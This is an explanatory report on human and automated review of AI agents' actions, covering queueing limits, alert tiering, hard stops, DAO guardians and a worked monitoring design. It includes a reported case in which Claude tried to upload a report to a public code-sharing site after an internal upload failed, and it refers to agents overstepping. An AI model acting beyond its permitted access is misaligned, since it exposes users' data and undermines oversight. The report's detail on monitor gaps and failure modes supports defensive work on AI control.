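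The main weakness of comparing reviewed and unreviewed actions is that the two groups may differ in other ways. A company with a harmful deal may keep it just below the reporting threshold to avoid scrutiny, which would make the unreviewed deals look worse for reasons unrelated to the quality of the review. Choosing at random which actions skip review would avoid this problem, but an organisation could justify it only for actions that are easy to reverse.

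The groups also have to be very large if harm is rare, as with catastrophic injuries in early drug trials.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

An ineffective review can do more damage than no review if people approve a dangerous system because they believe someone is checking it. Green, who makes this argument about government algorithms, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by computer, stressing human discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask.

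The policies then make flawed systems easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court had concerns about the accuracy and fairness of a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but it let judges consult the program in sentencing, reasoning that the judges still had discretion.

Human oversight can also shift blame to frontline staff. Police in Detroit arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a poor investigation, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to introduce the system.

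Sterz and colleagues reply that people have sometimes caught automated systems' errors, and that lawmakers' reliance on oversight makes it more important to define what effective oversight requires. The Allegheny County evaluation supports them. The airport's covert tests also support them, since trained screeners caught most of the real items, although those screeners were not checking an algorithm's advice.

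Failures of oversight may also have causes that an employer can change. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues in *How Context Matters* (2025) that research has concentrated on people's tendency to trust computers too much. She found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped how staff in the Polish job centres supervised the program. Counsellors with more time and no extra paperwork for disagreeing might have overridden it more often, though not necessarily more accurately.

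The evidence on algorithms may not apply fully to AI agents. Green points out that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than people do, and then ask those same people to correct its predictions. Someone reviewing an agent's command doesn't always face this problem, because they may be a worse programmer than the agent and still know that a database contains the only copy of a customer's records.

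Green does not propose removing people from these decisions. He wants each agency to test whether people can oversee an algorithm before the agency adopts it, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would have to publish its evidence and win public approval, then monitor how staff use the system. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test.

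Better oversight would not answer all of his objections. He thinks some uses of an algorithm, such as police surveillance that violates people's rights, would remain unjust even if reviewers caught every error. A high catch rate could even make such a system harder to oppose.

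## What staff, tools and alerts does a delay need?

A delay window needs enough reviewers to read the pending actions before time runs out. It also needs tools that pick out the actions worth reading, alerts that reach a particular person, and someone on duty who can cancel an action. Hospitals have run trials of alerts, but most advice on staffing is based on arithmetic and a few incidents.

### How much review fits into the window?

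Suppose new items arrive at an average of λ an hour, one reviewer can handle μ an hour, and each item takes effect *T* hours after it arrives. If λ is below μ, the share of items that the reviewer has not finished when their time runs out is

e^(−(μ − λ)*T*)

The formula describes a simple queue in the long run. It assumes that items arrive at random, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that the reviewer never takes a break and always picks the oldest item. The table shows the results for a one-hour window and a reviewer who handles 10 items an hour. In the last column, the reviewer skips any item whose hour ran out before she reached it.

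| Items arriving per hour | Not finished in time, if she reads every item | Not finished in time, if she skips expired items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 8 | 14% | 5% |
| 9.5 | 61% | 13% |
| 12 | Eventually all | 34% |

At 9.5 items an hour, the reviewer is fast enough to read everything, but most of her reviews come too late because the items have already taken effect. A manager may mistake her being busy 95% of the time for efficiency. Skipping expired items helps a great deal if actions go ahead when no one responds, but if they need a response to proceed, a skipped item stays blocked.

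To keep the unfinished share below 1%, the spare capacity μ − λ must be at least 4.6/*T*. That is 4.6 items an hour for a one-hour window, about 28 an hour for a ten-minute window, and one every five hours for a full-day window. A longer window can therefore make up for a small staff, if the staff can keep up on average.

Reviewers also finish more items when they share a queue. Two reviewers with separate queues, each receiving 9.5 items an hour, leave 61% of items unfinished. If they share one queue receiving 19 an hour, they leave 38%. The software can assign each item to whoever opens it, so that reviewers don't leave the hard ones to each other.

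Real queues are often worse than the formula predicts, because AI agents may submit actions in bursts and reviewers go home at night. The formula also measures only whether a reviewer finishes an item, not whether she notices what is wrong with it.

### AI output and the people who check it

AI can increase λ much faster than an organisation can hire. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing to sell shares, each of its engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

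If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 45 hours a day, so some of that code must get a lighter review or be reviewed by a program. Infobae reports that Claude also reviews code at Anthropic. The filing does not define a contribution or give the share of code that goes into use without human changes, so the work that needs checking could have grown by much less than 45 times.

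Anthropic's search for security flaws in other people's software shows a queue more clearly. When researchers find a flaw, they usually tell the software's maintainers privately and wait before publishing the details, so that a fix can be ready before attackers read about the flaw. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or once a fix is out.

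The table compares the figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

If both counts cover the same kinds of finding, maintainers received about 21 reports a day over these five months and fixed about three flaws a day. Many of the November reports were recent, so their maintainers still had time to act. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports had no known fix more than five months later, which is longer than the 90-day window that was standard at the time. Some of the 967 were probably false alarms or flaws that maintainers chose not to fix.

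Reviewers are already scarce before the reports go out. Claude had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and the outside security firms that check them had reviewed 6,376, or about one in six. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. It has sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the independent check, sometimes at their request. This gets reports out sooner but leaves the maintainers to identify the false alarms.

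Maintainers also have limited capacity. Some asked Anthropic to slow down, and a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, about seven and a half each. At two weeks per fix, a maintainer working on one report at a time would finish two within 30 days and need 15 weeks for all of them. Anthropic now says it tries to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, which amounts to lowering λ.

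Waiting in a queue can also waste the work that went into an item. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic told them. Garrity also found that the public records were inconsistent, since Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes but its detailed ledger marked only 202 findings as fixed. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still open.

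### Sorting alerts by severity

When reviewers cannot read everything carefully, they should read the most dangerous items first. Hospitals have tried this with warnings about drugs that interact badly. Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same list of interactions. One sorted its warnings into three levels:

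- For the most severe interactions, the doctor could not continue without dropping one of the drugs.
- For moderate ones, the doctor had to give a reason to override the warning.
- For minor ones, the software showed a note that did not interrupt the doctor.

The other hospital interrupted doctors in the same way for every interaction. Doctors there accepted 34% of the most severe warnings, compared with 100% at the hospital that sorted them. The 100% is weak evidence about attention, because the software did not let doctors override those warnings. Moderate warnings are better evidence because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these at the hospital with sorted warnings and 10% at the other. But the researchers did not assign hospitals to the two systems at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

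Sorting works only if few items end up in the top group. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of software flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. If nine in ten items are rated urgent, starting with those saves a reviewer almost no time. An organisation can prevent this by having the program pick a fixed number of items, such as the 20 most dangerous each day, or by checking its ratings against those of people who know the system.

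### Compulsory stops

A stop that reviewers cannot easily override gets more compliance, but it can block something urgent. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an almost compulsory stop in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to ordinary practice or to a stop that appeared when they ordered the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can raise the risk of bleeding.

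Clinicians who met the stop dropped the order for at least ten minutes in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the other group. But the stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and the trial ended early. Four delays are too few to estimate how often such a stop does harm, but they show why clinicians need a quick way to reach someone who can make an exception.

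Claude Code has a similar stop for sending code or passwords to outsiders. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve such an action, even if the user asks for it, and companies can add their own forbidden actions. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally, so a person decides on any exception. But someone who leaves auto mode to allow one command may forget to turn it back on.

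Some blockchain projects write rules that need no reviewer. Elem and Talmon describe a system in which a project lists things that must never happen, such as a borrower going from safe to insolvent in a single transaction. The network simulates each transaction and drops any that breaks a rule. Such rules suit harms that a programmer can define exactly in advance. They would not help a reviewer tell a genuine sale from a takeover that uses the same function.

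### The alert that reached someone at Reserve

In the early hours of 4 February 2026, an attacker submitted a proposal to replace two of hyUSD's main contracts with unpublished code. hyUSD, a dollar token on the Reserve platform, had been dormant for more than a year. About $80,000 was at risk, along with all the governance tokens that people had locked up in hyUSD.

An alert appeared in the workplace chat of ABC Labs, the company that develops Reserve. According to Hypernative's *How Reserve Secures a DTF Ecosystem Built on Decentralized Control* (2026), the team looked up the proposer's address and the new contract, confirmed there was a problem, and told token holders on Telegram. The holders locked up enough tokens to outvote the attacker, who withdrew within 24 hours.

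ABC Labs has a written procedure for such alerts:

1. Every governance event appears in the team's chat.
2. If the event is critical, a paging service also contacts the person on call.
3. An engineer reviews every alert.
4. If the activity looks suspicious, the team meets and follows a set plan.

The team also treats a proposal as riskier if nobody discussed it on the forum first, especially if it changes a contract or someone's permissions. Attackers can easily skip the forum, but doing so makes the team more likely to notice them. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) suggests another warning sign, a large payment to an address the treasury has never paid before, as in BonkDAO's malicious proposal.

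Hypernative sells the monitoring system that ABC Labs used, so it has a commercial interest in this account, although the account quotes Reserve's director of engineering, Patrick McKelvy. Sorting alerts by severity may also have mattered less than the company implies. ABC Labs had previously run its own program, which reported that a proposal existed but not what it would do. For a token that had been dormant for a year, any proposal would have been suspicious. Better sorting would matter more for a busy DAO, where a malicious proposal appears among ordinary ones.

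McKelvy thought the old program was too fragile to rely on, partly because his team had to keep checking that it was still running. After the attack, ABC Labs added louder alerts for some critical actions it had previously watched less closely. It expects that people won't be able to follow every DAO on the platform once there are hundreds or thousands.

### A roster, a deputy and a working stop button

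An alert needs a recipient who is awake and able to act. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 full-time jobs, or about five people after allowing for holidays and illness. If the organisation cannot pay for that, it can let risky actions wait overnight and keep someone on call for the few that are urgent. Either way, it should pay people for the hours they watch, whether or not they catch an attack.

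When a group shares the power to cancel, the number of signatures required affects whether it can act in time. Suppose five people share that power, and each has a 50% chance of answering within an hour at night, independently of the others. If cancelling takes three signatures, the group has a 50% chance of getting them within the hour. If any one member can cancel, the chance is 97%. Spending money should take several signatures, but one is often enough to stop an action, as long as the whole group can later reverse a bad decision to stop.

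ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for the Ethereum blockchain, designed a council that can cancel proposals in the timelock but cannot start or change them. One essential requirement in the design discussion was that signers be available in an emergency. Under the plan, anyone can take away the council's power after two years, so an attacker who captured the council could not block that removal forever.

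A narrow power to stop may work as well as a broad one. Across 705 cryptocurrency thefts and exploits, Elem and Talmon found that responses limited to one account or feature contained the damage at least as often as those that shut down a whole project or network, and the typical narrow response was slightly faster. This does not prove that narrowness helped, because people may use broad measures mainly against the worst attacks. A person woken at night will also probably be more willing to pause one agent than the whole company.

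Organisations also need to test that the stop works. According to Tally's *SIP0.5* (2026), a DAO proposal, the DAO had appointed guardians who could pause its contracts on four blockchains, but had left out a fifth that it added later. Pausing contracts there took five days because it required a vote and a timelock.

A guardian's appointment also needs an expiry date in the future for the code to recognise it. The default date is zero, so somebody who granted the role and forgot to set the date would have created a guardian whose pause button did nothing. The proposal therefore included a step for members to check afterwards that the code listed the guardian as active.

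The proposal took nearly eight days from publication to execution. Under it, the guardians' power will expire on 15 January 2027 unless members renew it. This expiry date protects against guardians who abuse their position, but someone has to put the renewal in a calendar.

### When a program should hand over to a person

Automated screening can reduce a queue to a size that people can read, as it does in Claude Code's auto mode, but it should not send every blocked action to a person. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action. The agent can often find a safer way to finish, and a person who had to approve every block would soon go back to approving prompts without reading them.

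Some cases do need a person:

- The action is hard to reverse and the stakes are high, whatever the program concludes.
- The agent or its user disputes a block.
- The program could not complete its check.
- The program keeps blocking the same agent, which suggests that one of them has misunderstood the task.

In an example Anthropic published from its own staff, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. Only a person at the company knew whether the report was confidential, so the user could answer easily.

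A useful alert shows the reviewer the command, its likely effect, why it was flagged, who asked for the task and how much time is left, with the stop button on the same screen. At Knight Capital, staff received 97 emails that contained almost none of this information.

Screening can also fail without anyone noticing, as the chat notifications at Build Finance did. The remedy is to regularly send it a known bad action and page someone through a separate channel if no alert follows.

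The organisation must also decide what happens to new actions while the program is down. Letting them run unchecked gives an attacker a reason to crash it. If they all go to people, the reviewers will face many times their usual load and either fall behind, as the FTC did when merger filings doubled in 2021, or stop reading. Holding the risky actions until the program is back is usually safer, as long as a named person can release an urgent one.

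### A design for 2,000 actions a day

Suppose an organisation's AI agents queue 2,000 actions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and five of those actions would do harm that is hard to undo. At six minutes per action, reading them all would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people reading for eight hours without a break. Sorting the actions first makes the review manageable.

| What happens to the action | Actions a day | Harmful ones |
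|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, so it runs at once | 1,500 | 0 |
| High stakes, such as payments, live databases and permissions, so two people read it | 40 | 2 |
| Ordinary, and the program clears it | 439 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary, and the program flags it, so one person reads it | 21 | 2.4 |

The table assumes that the program catches 80% of the harmful ordinary actions and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. The 80% is slightly cautious, since Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The table also assumes that a reviewer blocks 80% of the harmful actions she reads, which is about the rate at which airport screeners found real items in covert tests.

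If the two readers of a high-stakes action make independent mistakes, they both miss a harmful one 4% of the time. About 1.2 of the five harmful actions then get through each day, so the catch rate is 77%. The program cleared roughly half of the actions that get through, and better reviewers could not prevent those misses. If both readers rely on the same misleading screen and always miss the same things, about 1.5 get through each day, so the second reader should use separate software.

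In **seeded tests**, the organisation plants ten harmless but bad-looking actions a day among the ordinary ones before the program screens them, and makes sure they cannot run. The program should flag about eight of them. After 30 days, the organisation knows the catch rates of the program and of the reviewers as a group to within about five percentage points, at least for actions like the planted ones. The tests also help with the prevalence effect by raising the share of harmful or planted actions in what reviewers read from 7% to about 18%.

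**Staff.** Reviewers receive about 69 items a day, including the tests. Forty need a second reading, which makes 109 readings, or 11 hours of work. Two reviewers are on duty from 08:00 to 20:00 every day, in shifts. This takes 168 staff hours a week, or about five full-time reviewers. They spend a little under half their time reading, which leaves room for breaks, busy hours and cases that need investigation.

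Actions that need a person stay blocked overnight, from 20:00 to 08:00. About 54 readings are waiting in the morning, and the two reviewers catch up by about 11:30. If 3% of the night's actions cannot wait, the person on call gets about one call a night. A deputy is also on call. If each independently has a 90% chance of answering within 15 minutes, there is a 99% chance that at least one answers and an 81% chance that both do. Either can stop an action, but both are needed to release a high-stakes one, so a missed call is more likely to delay work than to allow harm.

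Once a month, without warning and sometimes at night, the organisation plants a high-stakes action to check that the person on call can cancel it. It also tests the screening program every hour with a known bad action. If the program fails, ordinary actions pile up at about 19 an hour. Reviewing them by hand would take nearly all of two reviewers' time, so the actions stay on hold until the program is working again and can check them. If it is still down after four hours, the agents stop queuing new ones.

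If the agents' output doubles, the reviewers will need 21 of their 24 hours a day just for reading, and the night's backlog will last until after 17:00. The organisation should hire more reviewers, or restrict what the agents may do, before it adds agents.

The evidence behind these requirements varies in strength, and none of the studies tested them together.

| Requirement | Rests on | Main evidence |
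|---|---|---|
| A quick exception to any compulsory stop | Trial | Strom and colleagues' randomised study |
| Planted items to make targets more common | Trial | Laboratory searches by students |
| A program that screens before people do | Trial | Anthropic's seeded test, in which the classifier caught far more than testers did |
| Alerts sorted by severity | Comparison of cases | Paterno and colleagues' two hospitals |
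| An alert that reaches a named team | Case | Reserve, where the attacker withdrew |
| Separate software for the second reader | Case | Bybit, where every signer saw the same false screen |
| A stop that staff have tested | Case | The DAO with no active guardian on one blockchain |
| Spare capacity, a deputy, and holding actions when screening fails | Reasoning | Arithmetic on assumed rates |

The design depends most on the assumption that reviewers block 80% of the harmful actions they read. Testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts blocked 13.6%. If these reviewers did no better, about 4.2 of the five harmful actions each day would get through with the same staff, software and roster. The planted actions would reveal this within days, because reviewers would approve about seven of the eight that reached them.
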